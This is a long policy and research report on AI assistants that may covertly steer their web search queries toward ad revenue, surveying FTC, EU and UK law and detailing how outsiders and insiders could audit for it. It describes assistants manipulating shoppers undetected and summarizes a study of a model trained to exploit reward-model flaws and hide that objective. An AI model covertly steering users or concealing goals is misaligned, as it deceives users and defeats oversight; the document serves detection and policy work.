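Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2002 letter to the consumer group Commercial Alert, summarized by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, FTC staff applied it to search engines. They wanted search engines to separate paid results from unpaid ones with clear and conspicuous disclosures. Staff wrote to the search companies in 2013 because ads had become harder to recognize, and the FTC warned that failing to distinguish ads clearly could be deceptive.

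The 2013 letters went to seven general search engines and 17 that specialized in shopping, travel or local business. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the principles apply whatever form search engines take in the future, so they probably cover an assistant that searches the web. In a cover letter, Engle (2013), who ran the FTC's advertising division, asked companies to make clear when results are "based at least in part on payment by a third party". The company in the test case has done what she asked, because the ad that the appliance shop paid for has a label and nobody paid for the pages that the assistant read.

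The FTC's endorsement guides don't help much either. They require people who recommend a product to disclose any connection with the seller that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the recommendation. For example, a reviewer who earns money from affiliate links must say so. A company that took a commission on the machines its assistant recommended would probably have to do the same, but the company in the test case takes none.

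The closest precedent is the FTC's case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told visitors that its rankings were objective when, according to the FTC, it "sold its rankings to the highest bidder". The final order, from 2020, bars LendEDU from misrepresenting how objective its rankings are or how compensation influences its content. The FTC also made the company pay $350,000. Lenders had bought their places in LendEDU's rankings, whereas no appliance maker bought a place in the assistant's answer. But the FTC's case rested on what LendEDU told its visitors, and an assistant's maker can face a similar case over what it tells users.

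### When the company has made a promise

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company said, left out or did something that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that this mattered to their decisions. If the company in the test case had told users that ads do not influence its answers, as OpenAI does, the FTC would have a strong argument, because ad revenue was the reason the user received advice about new machines.

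The company probably could not defend itself by arguing that the promise covers only the writing of the answer, because the law goes by what a reasonable consumer would understand. The FTC also presumes that express claims matter to consumers (Sayyed, 2026, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*).

Proving the case would be harder. A company's motive is normally irrelevant to deception, but to prove that a promise about what influences an answer was false, the FTC would have to show that ad revenue changed the query, probably from training records or internal tests. It can demand such records. In 2025 it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to report on how they make money, among other things, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), although that inquiry was about children's safety.

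A company that has made no such promise would be in a better position, though a proposal the FTC published in July 2026 could change this. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies have led people to expect the best output their systems can produce, so a company is likely to deceive users if it steers outputs "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users" without telling them. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes this passage and notes that the FTC lists profit among the possible motives.

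Read literally, the proposal covers the test case, because the user wanted to repair a machine and the company steered the answer towards buying one. The company could avoid liability only by disclosing the practice. According to Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026), companies can currently argue that users have no particular expectations about a system's internal aims, but under the proposal the FTC would start by assuming that they do.

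The FTC wants disclosure to be more prominent and persistent the further an assistant's behavior departs from what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. In the test case, the company might have to put a notice beside the answer telling users that it favors searches that earn it more money. Few companies would want to display that, so a strict disclosure rule might end the practice without banning it. But Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* points out that the FTC gives little guidance on which disclosures would be adequate.

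However, the proposal is a weak basis for a case about ad revenue. A policy statement does not bind the courts, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since the comment period closed on 31 July. The FTC (2026) presented the proposal as a response to companies that distort their systems' outputs for "ideological ends". Its examples concern political bias and a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, not advertising.

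In a comment on the website of the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed also objects that the FTC infers a single promise by the whole industry from several companies' slogans, such as "Meet your thinking partner". Courts usually treat such slogans as puffery, boasts that nobody takes literally. When an implied promise is not obvious from the words, the FTC needs evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understood it that way. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check what an AI system tells them, but Sayyed replies that this shows how much people rely on the systems, not what they believe about the systems' training. The International Center for Law & Economics examined the main companies' claims and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcing the statement.

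These objections are weaker against the test case than against the FTC's political examples. Sayyed would let the FTC act on claims it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted particular sources. A promise that ads do not influence answers is much closer to a verifiable claim than a slogan is. He also argues that the FTC should treat undisclosed aims alike whatever their content, which would include making money. Most people probably expect an assistant to look for repair advice when they ask for it, and a survey could test this.

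The FTC could instead call the practice unfair, even if the company had promised nothing. It would have to show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. Someone who buys a $700 machine when a $30 door seal would have fixed the old one loses $670, and can hardly avoid that loss when they cannot see the search. But some users would have needed a new machine anyway, and the company would argue that ads pay for a free service. The FTC would need to know how many people were worse off, which would be difficult to estimate without running both searches for many similar requests.

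### A bill about ads in assistants

In August 2026, Democratic congressman Seth Magaziner drafted the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that directly addresses commercial influence on AI assistants. It would apply to any consumer service with more than 50,000 monthly users. Companies would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement influenced an answer, including by causing it to mention or leave out a brand. The notice would have to appear before or with the answer and be visible without scrolling.

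The bill covers advice and how-to answers as well as requests for products, so it could apply to a question about a leak. Whether it covers the test case depends on its definition of a commercial arrangement, which is an exchange of money or something else of value "that influences the content of an AI-generated response". The appliance shop paid the company for an ad, and the prospect of such payments led the company to change the query. A court might accept that as influence, but the company would reply that the shop bought only the space below the answer, perhaps long after the training had finished. The bill does not mention search queries or a company's general interest in ad revenue, and adding both would settle the question.

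Users could also ask whether a commercial arrangement had affected an answer, and companies could not instruct an assistant to deny one. This would help if the system prompt named a sponsor, but less in the test case, because a model that learned to favor buying queries during training may be unable to identify the cause and could deny any commercial influence without lying. Each company would have to keep an internal register of its arrangements with outside firms, but the register would not necessarily cover how the company had trained its own model.

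Another clause covers answers that draw on retrieved material provided or funded by a third party under a commercial arrangement. If the clause covers "best of" lists that earn affiliate commissions, a large share of shopping answers would need a notice, and users might soon stop reading the notices. If it covers only sources that have a deal with the assistant's maker, it would exclude most of those lists.

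The proposed penalties are large compared with what a company could gain from steering a conversation. An injured user could claim the greater of actual losses or up to $1,000 per violation, and a court could triple the award if the company acted knowingly. In the earlier example, steering earned an extra 2.8 cents per conversation. At $1,000 per award, a company would lose money by steering if more than about one steered conversation in 36,000 led to a successful claim. By comparison, it could recover LendEDU's $350,000 payment by steering 12.5 million conversations. However, the penalties would deter companies only if someone could detect the steering, because users who never find out about it cannot sue.

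### ChatGPT under EU law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines, which have the heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first chatbot to receive this status. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million. The additional duties begin around the start of 2027.

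Several EU rules seem relevant to the test case, but most concern ads or rankings.

| EU rule | What it requires | How it applies to the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms must mark each ad and identify who is behind it | Written for platforms, not search engines; the ad has a label in any case |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems | Written for platforms, not search engines |
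| Digital Services Act, Article 39 | Very large platforms and search engines must keep a public archive of their ads | The archive would contain the shop's ad but not the query |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, list of banned practices | Companies must disclose ads and payments for a higher ranking in search results | Nobody paid for a higher ranking |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Search engines must describe their main ranking parameters and any effect of payment | Arguable |
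| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Designated "gatekeepers" must not rank their own products or services above similar ones from others | The company does not sell washing machines |

The duty to describe ranking parameters comes closest to covering the query. If revenue determines the query, it also determines which pages can appear, so it is arguably one of the most important influences on the ranking. The company could answer that a ranking only orders the pages a search has found, and that the assistant never searched for a repair guide, so it didn't rank one lower. Even if the rule did apply, a general description on a help page would satisfy it, and search engines don't have to reveal their algorithms or details that would help people manipulate results. The Commission also proposed repealing this regulation in November 2025.

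The directive's general ban on misleading omissions is a better fit. A company breaks it by hiding the commercial intent of a practice when that intent is not obvious from the context and hiding it is likely to change what consumers decide to buy. The ad's label could even count against the company, because users who see "Sponsored" on one item may reasonably assume that everything above it is free of commercial influence. The company would probably argue that people know a free assistant has to make money somehow, but people can know that an assistant shows ads without knowing that it replaces a search for repairs with one for new machines.

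The Digital Services Act may also bring the practice to a regulator's attention without requiring the company to tell users. Very large search engines must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to consumer protection, and consider how their algorithms and ad systems contribute. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect OpenAI's assessment to cover its advertising system. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and how far the duties extend to conversations without a search is less clear. That uncertainty matters little for query steering, which happens only when ChatGPT searches.

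The Commission and independent auditors will examine these assessments, and OpenAI will have to publish them but may remove confidential information. The Commission designated the first services in April 2023, and their public reports appeared in November 2024, 15 months after the duties began. A similar delay would put ChatGPT's first public report in spring 2028.

The Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preference already covers Google Search but not ChatGPT, although Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's new status makes its designation under the act more plausible. The ban would matter if Google's AI Mode steered its queries to favor Google's own flight or shopping services, but not if it steered them towards unrelated companies that buy ads. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalization, and scheduled its proposal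 for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so it is unlikely to apply to assistants for several years.

### Britain's rules

In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose special rules on it. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the CMA proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly and give businesses a proper way to complain. As with the EU rules, a business could complain about its ranking much more easily than about a query it never saw.

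British consumer law is a more promising route. It bans misleading omissions much as EU law does, and since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. The CMA's 2026 guidance on AI agents makes businesses responsible for what their agents do, as they are for what their staff do. If a repair shop's receptionist sent every caller with a leak to the sales desk, the shop could not excuse itself by labeling its posters as advertising. By the same reasoning, labeling ads might not excuse a company whose assistant skews its hidden queries toward sales, though no British court has tested this.

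### Do people notice ad labels?

All of these rules depend on disclosure changing what people understand, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In their 2013 letters, FTC staff cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not distinguish the ads at the top of the page from ordinary results.

Clearer labels can help people recognize ads. In *Advertising Disclosures* (2012), Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist changed the label on search ads to "Paid Advertisement" for a random group of users. Those users clicked about a quarter fewer ads than users who saw "Sponsored links" or "Ads". This suggests that some people had clicked without realizing the links were paid for.

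Labels may work less well in a conversation. When Salvi and colleagues added "Sponsored" labels to the books in their shopping experiment, the assistant remained about as persuasive. A label shows who paid, but the shopper still doesn't see the arguments for other books that the assistant left out.

An experiment by Zac and Gal shows how much an assistant can influence purchases when there is no payment to disclose. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. People who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search, even though they trusted the assistants less than the others trusted search. Spending rose most, by more than one euro on average, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards expensive products, and participants did not detect the manipulation. The items bought with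 an assistant had no better customer ratings on Amazon, though ratings are a rough measure of clothing quality.

### Should assistants show their queries?

If a law required assistants to show their issued queries, the user in the test case could see that the assistant had searched for new washing machines. Copilot already has a button that shows its Bing queries, so showing them is possible. It would take companies little work, because they already have the queries.

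The obvious objection to showing users the queries is clutter. A comparison can take ten or more searches, and most people don't want to read a list of them before they get their answer. Putting the list behind a button would solve that problem, but then few users would see it. The button could still protect users who never click it, because a company would have to assume that a journalist or a competitor might.

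Companies may also claim that their queries are trade secrets. The case for secrecy is fairly weak because marketing firms already read millions of ChatGPT's queries with browser tools and use them to advise their clients. Showing each user the queries from their own conversation would reveal much less than publishing the model's instructions or training rewards. It might help sellers write pages that match the queries, but now only the firms that can afford tracking software have that advantage.

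American companies could challenge such a law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Sayyed notes that mandatory commercial disclosures have to be factual and uncontroversial. A list of queries is clearly factual, but a rule that forced a company to say it puts profit before its users would be much harder to defend.

The more serious weakness is that a query does not show why the assistant issued it. A user who sees "buy front load washer" may conclude that the assistant thinks the old machine is beyond repair. To spot the problem, the user would have to notice that the assistant never searched for repairs. A sentence in the answer might be more useful than the full list of queries. The assistant could say that it looked only at new machines and did not check what a repair would cost.

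Disclosing the sources would help even less. Srinivasan proposes a standard called "assistant neutrality", under which an assistant would disclose what it relied on, with links where possible. She chose it partly because it is a light requirement; in 2013 the FTC had declined to impose any general duty of neutrality on Google's search results. The assistant in the test case would comply if it linked to every washing machine review it had read.

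### A duty of loyalty

Disclosure rules allow a company to steer its users as long as it tells them, whereas a duty of loyalty would require it to act in their interests, much as a lawyer must for a client. Zac and Gal think such duties deserve serious consideration for assistants, because consumer law focuses on false claims, omissions or identifiable ads, while an assistant can influence people through what it shows them and how it describes it. In the u + λr model, disclosure rules would allow λ to be above zero if the company admitted it, and a duty of loyalty would require λ to be zero.

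It is hard to decide what loyalty requires in a particular conversation. A loyal adviser might well suggest replacing an eight-year-old machine, and a court could not sensibly review millions of such judgments. It is also unclear whether a company would break the duty if its assistant favored famous brands because of its training data, with no payment involved. In Zac and Gal's experiment, the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini also led people to spend more, although nobody had told the chatbots to do so.

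A narrower rule would regulate how the company builds the assistant instead of judging each answer. It could bar companies from using ad revenue in the instructions or training rewards of the model that writes the queries, or to choose between versions of that model. Regulators could check this in the company's records, and the company in the test case would clearly have broken the rule. The rule would also stop a company from letting revenue decide between two equally good queries, but users would lose little.

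## How can outsiders detect steered queries?

An outsider can look for query steering by collecting the queries an assistant issues with and without an advertising incentive, then checking whether they differ by more than chance. It is difficult to find two conditions that differ only in the incentive. Even a well-designed outside test would miss some kinds of steering, and finding those requires access to the company's own records.

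### Capturing the queries

Outsiders can collect queries most easily through the API, the interface that lets programmers use a company's models in their own software. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, its API lists each search the model ran and each page it opened. On request, it also returns every web address the model consulted, often more than the answer cites. Google also lists the queries behind a Gemini answer.

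OpenAI warns that the entry for a search in these records will "usually (but not always)" include the query. An auditor should report how many queries are missing in each condition, because a difference in missing queries can look like a difference in behavior. One of OpenAI's interfaces also searches the web for every request, so an auditor can't use it to learn which requests would normally lead to a search. A newer one lets the model decide whether to search.

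Monaco and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returns a model's searches in the order it made them, but Google's and Perplexity's do not. With Gemini or Perplexity, an auditor can therefore count the brands the model added to its queries, but can't easily tell which were in the first query and so came from the model's memory.

The main risk for auditors is testing only through the API, which carries no ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that API users saw none when OpenAI began its ad test. An API audit may therefore examine a version of the assistant in which steering would earn OpenAI no ad revenue. Even if the audit finds no steering, the free version of ChatGPT could still be steering its queries.

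To test ChatGPT with ads, an auditor needs a Free or Go account in a country where OpenAI shows them. The auditor can read the queries in the browser, where every request is visible as plain text, according to Kitsul (2026), a Princeton thesis on ChatGPT's network traffic. *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks* explains how to find the queries with Chrome's built-in developer tools. One captured line held the query "Zendesk AI agents pricing 2026", the website to search and the number 30, which may be the maximum age of the results in days. But these captures came from a single Plus account, which has no ads.

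Browser captures also break easily. Between 16 and 20 August 2026, OpenAI changed the format of ChatGPT's searches, and the field that some capture tools read disappeared. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT Search* had described a change in the opposite direction that spring. After such a change, a tool might wrongly report that ChatGPT had stopped searching. Auditors should keep the raw traffic so they can extract the queries again.

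Outsiders also need to collect more than ordinary web searches. ChatGPT has separate lookups for products and local businesses, and one captured product lookup contained only the names of three robot vacuums. An audit that ignored these lookups would miss many of the brand names that matter most to advertisers.

Logs donated by users are the best record of what people ask. Amani and colleagues collected such logs, but the volunteers who donate them may not be typical users. For an audit of advertising, donors would also have to state their country, plan and ad settings. Researchers could then remove personal details from the donated requests and send them from test accounts with and without ads.

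Asking the assistant about its own behavior is unreliable. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* says in the rest of its title that ChatGPT was wrong, according to OpenAI. Search Engine Land had more success asking ChatGPT about its search tools, and dozens of users got identical descriptions, probably because the model is given a written description of those tools. It has no such description of habits it picked up in training.

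### Matched requests and repeated runs

A matched-pair audit sends an assistant requests that differ in only one respect and compares how it responds. Suppose sellers of washing machines advertise in ChatGPT and sellers of dishwashers don't. An auditor could ask about a leak in each kind of machine and count how often ChatGPT searches for a replacement. Dishwashers may be cheaper to replace or harder to repair, so a difference within a single pair would be weak evidence that advertising caused it. The auditor would need many pairs of products, and could repeat the test if dishwasher sellers began to advertise.

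Xiao and Yu use a simple formula for this kind of comparison:

effect = average of (outcome under condition A − outcome under condition B)

Each outcome is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the effect is the average difference between the two conditions across all requests with a usable result in both. If ChatGPT issues a buying query for 30 of 200 requests with ads and for 22 of the same 200 without them, the effect is 4 percentage points.

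An auditor testing an instruction to favor a sponsor should compare it with a neutral instruction of the same length. Xiao and Yu used a similar control when they gave models a record of ten failed search steps and tested whether they changed strategy. They compared this with an equally long record of neutral steps, so that length alone could not explain the result. The failed steps made Qwen3-Next 63.5 percentage points less likely to change strategy, while the effect on eight other models ranged from 0 to 17.4 points. The auditor should also start each request in a new conversation with memory turned off, since earlier exchanges can change how a model searches.

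Assistants vary their queries even when the prompt stays the same. For *Identifying Signal from Noise*, the agency Seer Interactive sent the same 100 prompts to Gemini 3 in 13 runs over a week. Gemini issued an average of 8.52 queries per prompt, but only eight queries in the whole study appeared in every run. An auditor who compared one run with ads and one without would find hundreds of differences that had nothing to do with advertising.

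Repeated runs show how large these chance differences are. The auditor first compares ad-free runs with one another, then checks whether the two conditions differ by more. Runs of the two conditions should alternate, because web pages and prices change from day to day. Pouryousef and colleagues did this in their test of ads in tools and opened a new session for every call.

### Turning ads on and off

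The closest available comparison is between Free accounts with ads on and those with ads off. The auditor should choose at random which accounts have ads. Accounts with ads off have a lower daily message limit, so the auditor should keep both groups below it. The setting may still change something besides the ads, such as how much searching OpenAI allows.

Comparing Free with Plus is a much weaker test, because queries might differ between the plans for reasons unrelated to ads. Search Engine Land reports that free users get fewer searches by default and that OpenAI may move them to a lighter model without telling them. In its tests, GPT-5.3 Instant usually ran two or three rounds of searches per response, while GPT-5.4 could run more than ten.

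*KBF* (2026) describes a way to check whether two services use the same model. The method asks questions with numerical answers near the edge of what a model knows, then counts how many answers differ from those of a reference model. Suppose the reference model contradicts its own stored answers at most 5% of the time. A service running the same model would then have less than a 5% chance of giving ten or more different answers to 100 questions, so ten differences would suggest another model. The method was designed for APIs, and an auditor using it on a chat app would have to prevent the app from looking up the answers.

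Failed accounts can also bias a comparison. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports setting up only 826 of 1,120 planned simulated users because the other accounts failed verification. If more accounts fail in one group than in the other, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

Small details about a simulated user may affect which ads appear. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study by Lurie and colleagues, who collected 3,602 ads with 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 in the household income associated with an account. If that rate held over a wide range, a $50,000 gap would lower the odds by about 64%. Researchers can also signal income unintentionally through the device they use. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit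 of TikTok ads, used device price as a stand-in for income, so an auditor of ChatGPT should use the same kind of device for both groups.

Even with ads turned on, about three quarters of commercial prompts produced no ad in SE Ranking's tests, reported in Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. If ChatGPT steered its queries only when an ad was available, and this raised brand injection by 12 percentage points in those conversations, the average rise across all commercial prompts would be only about 3 points.

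An auditor can use a small pilot study to find prompts that often attract ads, then count every run of those prompts in the main test, with or without an ad. This is safer than studying only the conversations that showed an ad, because a search for new washing machines can itself attract an appliance ad, and the ad would then seem to have caused the search.

An auditor can use topics that OpenAI excludes from advertising, such as health, as a check. If turning ads on appears to change ChatGPT's health queries as much as its appliance queries, the two groups of accounts probably differ in some way that the auditor has missed.

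### Comparing countries

OpenAI introduced ads in different countries at different times, so an auditor can compare a country's queries before and after the launch with those from a country that still had no ads. The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, is

effect = (after − before, country with ads) − (after − before, country without ads)

Suppose brand injection rises from 26% to 30% in Britain and from 26% to 29% in the country without ads. The estimated effect of the ads is 1 percentage point, because the other 3 points of Britain's rise also occurred in the country without ads.

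Without the second country as a comparison, ordinary updates could easily look like steering. OpenAI announced the British launch on 11 August, days before ChatGPT's search format changed. In the United States, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 4 March, less than a month after the ad test began. Search Engine Land reported that the average number of websites cited in a response then fell from 19 to 15. When Seer Interactive blamed ads for changes in ChatGPT, its only control was a 17-day period in November 2025.

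A comparison country removes the effect of an update only if the update reaches both countries at the same time. Suitable countries are also becoming scarce as OpenAI introduces ads in more places. An auditor who wants to test later launches needs to save queries from those countries beforehand.

Using a VPN to make one computer appear to be in several countries is less reliable than using accounts run by people in each country. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search*, a VPN can affect the location that ChatGPT infers, which can change its local searches. Even with local accounts, the auditor should compare changes over time instead of raw rates, because people in different countries use different languages and buy different brands.

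### Four ways to measure a change

An auditor who has captured the queries still has to decide what counts as a sign of steering. Each of the four measures below could also rise for reasons unrelated to steering.

| Measure | Calculation | Innocent reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Brand-injection rate | Queries with a brand the user did not name ÷ all queries | The assistant looks up more of the names it finds on web pages |
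| Shift to buying | Informational requests with at least one buying query ÷ all informational requests | The assistant issues more queries per request |
| Advertiser share | Added brands that currently advertise ÷ all added brands | Well-known brands advertise more |
| Change in pages | Share of shopping pages found by the issued queries − share found by the user's own words | The user's words work badly in a search engine |

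The number of queries per request can distort the second measure. If every query has an independent 5% chance of being about buying, a request that leads to three queries has a 14% chance of producing at least one buying query, and a request that leads to ten has a 40% chance. An auditor should therefore also report the share of all queries that are about buying.

Researchers need rules for what counts as a brand or a buying query, and Maier and colleagues warn that minor details of implementation can produce large differences in measured effects. It helps to write the rules before collecting the data and to keep the people or models applying them from knowing which queries came from accounts with ads. Monaco and colleagues used a language model to find brand names in answers, then checked 30 answers by hand and found that 96% of the names were correct.

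The share of added brands that advertise means little without an estimate of how many would do so by chance. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* set a baseline for ad relevance by randomly pairing ads with unrelated queries and measuring their similarity. An auditor could set a baseline for added brands by replacing each with another of similar popularity from the same industry. If 40% of the added brands advertise and 38% of the replacements do, the excess is only 2 points. The evidence would be stronger if ChatGPT added a brand more often during that brand's ad campaign than before or after it, though news about the brand or a new product could have the same effect.

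For the last measure, the auditor runs the user's own words and the issued queries through the same search engine at the same time. Microsoft's *Web search* describes a developer service that can send the user's query straight to the search tool, which would make it easier to run the user's own words. Suppose a user asks about a leaking washing machine, and two of the ten pages found with the user's own words are shops or buying guides, compared with five of the ten found with the issued queries. Rewriting has raised the share of such pages by 30 percentage points. If it does the same in the ad-free version, advertising is probably not the reason.

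Recording which results the assistant opens and what it finally recommends also helps. In Xiao and Yu's test with suggested wrong answers, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse largely because its searches missed the contrary evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5's searches found that evidence as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15.2 points. The final answers alone would not have shown this difference between the two models.

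Citations can't replace this record. In one ChatGPT conversation captured for *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks*, 84 of the 221 retrieved entries were Reddit threads, and the answer cited none of them.

### How many queries are enough?

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in brand injection from 26% to 29%. The starting rate is close to Seer's figure for Gemini 3. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent queries needed in each group is about

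n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.26 and p₂ is 0.29. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen 5% significance level and 80% power. The sum in square brackets is 0.1924 + 0.2059 = 0.3983, and the squared difference between p₁ and p₂ is 0.0009, so the formula gives about 3,500 queries per group.

The auditor would need far more queries to detect a smaller effect, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number required. Detecting a rise from 26% to 27%, for example, would take about 30,600 queries in each group. A company that steers only slightly is therefore more likely to go undetected.

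The formula also assumes that the queries are independent, which they are not. If one query about payroll software names ADP, others from the same request are more likely to do so. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of queries per prompt and ρ (rho) measures how closely related they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical in whether they name a brand. With Seer's average of 8.52 queries per prompt and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.75. The auditor would need about 6,100 queries from roughly 710 different prompts in each group. If ρ were 0.3, the numbers would rise to about 11,300 queries and 1,330 prompts.

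Repeating a few prompts many times is a poor way to reach these numbers. Seer's 13 runs produced about 11,000 queries from only 100 prompts, or about 111 per prompt. If ρ is 0.1, those queries are about as informative as 925 independent ones. The repeats help estimate how much the queries for those 100 prompts vary by chance, but they don't show how the assistant handles other requests.

Sending the same prompts under both conditions can reduce the number of prompts an auditor needs, because it removes differences between prompts from the comparison. If the change in brand injection per prompt has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 545 prompts, each sent under both conditions, would be enough to detect an average rise of 3 points. A pilot study can replace the assumed standard deviation with an estimate from data.

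An audit that checks four measures in each of five countries involves 20 tests. If each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, on average one will suggest steering even when there is none. The auditor should choose one main measure in advance or apply a stricter standard to every test.

### Steering that outside tests would miss

If an assistant issues more buying queries when ads are on in a well-run test, that is strong evidence that the ad setting affects its searches. The result doesn't explain why. Someone may have written an instruction to favor shopping, or the company may have picked the version that did best in product tests without looking at its queries. Both are equally bad for the user, but the company would need to fix different things.

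Outside tests are much worse at finding steering that affects everyone. If OpenAI rewarded one model for attracting ad revenue and gave that model to all users, it would issue the same slanted queries for accounts with ads on and off. The comparison between countries would fail too, because queries would change in both. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, users can't check for subtle favoritism without access to the training data or details of the company's fine-tuning.

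Auditors could compare an assistant's queries with those of an assistant from a company without ads, but the second assistant has different training and may use a different search index. Comparing the assistant with an older version of itself has similar problems. Auditors could also give the same requests to repair technicians and consumer advisers and ask what they would search for. If the assistant searched for new washing machines twice as often as these experts did, it would probably be giving bad advice. But the comparison would not prove that ad revenue was responsible, because the assistant's training data might be full of shopping pages.

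A company should not cite an audit that finds no clear difference as proof that its searches are neutral. If the audit estimates the effect of ads at 0.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from −2 to 3, the true effect could still be a rise of 3 points.

### What an inside review could check

A reviewer inside the company could start with the system prompt. Outsiders have extracted parts of ChatGPT's system prompt, and Search Engine Land reports that they include a paragraph of policy on who sees ads. That paragraph alone is no sign of steering, since the model may need it to answer users' questions about ads. A reviewer with the full prompt could check whether anything in it encourages shopping searches, then remove that part and run the same requests again.

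The reviewer would next examine the rewards used in training. A term for ad revenue would be easy to recognize. Rewards for clicks or longer conversations would be harder to judge, because they can favor shopping even if they don't measure revenue. The reviewer could score pairs of attempts in which the answers were equally useful but only one attempt included a buying query. If the attempts with buying queries consistently received higher rewards, training would push the model towards issuing such queries.

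Records of product launches may be even more revealing. In the earlier example, version B lowered average answer quality by 0.003 and raised revenue by $0.0014 per request. If the company chose B because of that revenue, it valued a dollar as much as at least 0.003 ÷ 0.0014, or about 2.1, units of quality, which is a minimum value for λ in the u + λr model. One decision may have another explanation, such as lower computing costs, but a long series of similar choices would show how much weight the company gave revenue.

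Companies may refuse to let outsiders read their code. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which one AI program inspects private code and another questions it and gives a verdict. The researchers tried the system on a draft of their own paper and the accompanying code. It answered their simple factual questions correctly and found that the code lacked two safeguards described in the draft, both of which limited how the audit ran. A similar audit could check whether any ad data reaches the program that trains an assistant. It would not reveal what managers discussed when they chose between two versions.

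Researchers can also examine a model for goals that its developer has not disclosed. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not find it.

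The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used tools that link its internal activity to recognizable concepts. Anthropic later built AI agents that could sometimes find the same objective by themselves. These methods might find a model that had learned to seek ad revenue as a goal, but they could easily miss one that merely issued a few more buying queries because the company had kept choosing the more profitable version. In that case, the launch records would be better evidence.

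European law may give some researchers access to part of this evidence. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission and national regulators can require very large platforms and search engines to provide data and explain how their algorithms work. Researchers can also apply for data to study systemic risks in the EU, including those to consumers. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If a national regulator approves them, it sends the company the request.

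ChatGPT's duties under these rules have not yet begun, so nobody has been able to test how well this works for its searches. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but would have to propose another way to provide the data. Researchers would have a stronger case if they asked for totals instead of conversations. For each randomized product test, OpenAI could report how many informational requests led to a buying query, how often the queries added a brand, and how much ad revenue each version earned. The rule on commercial interests would probably exclude marketing firms.
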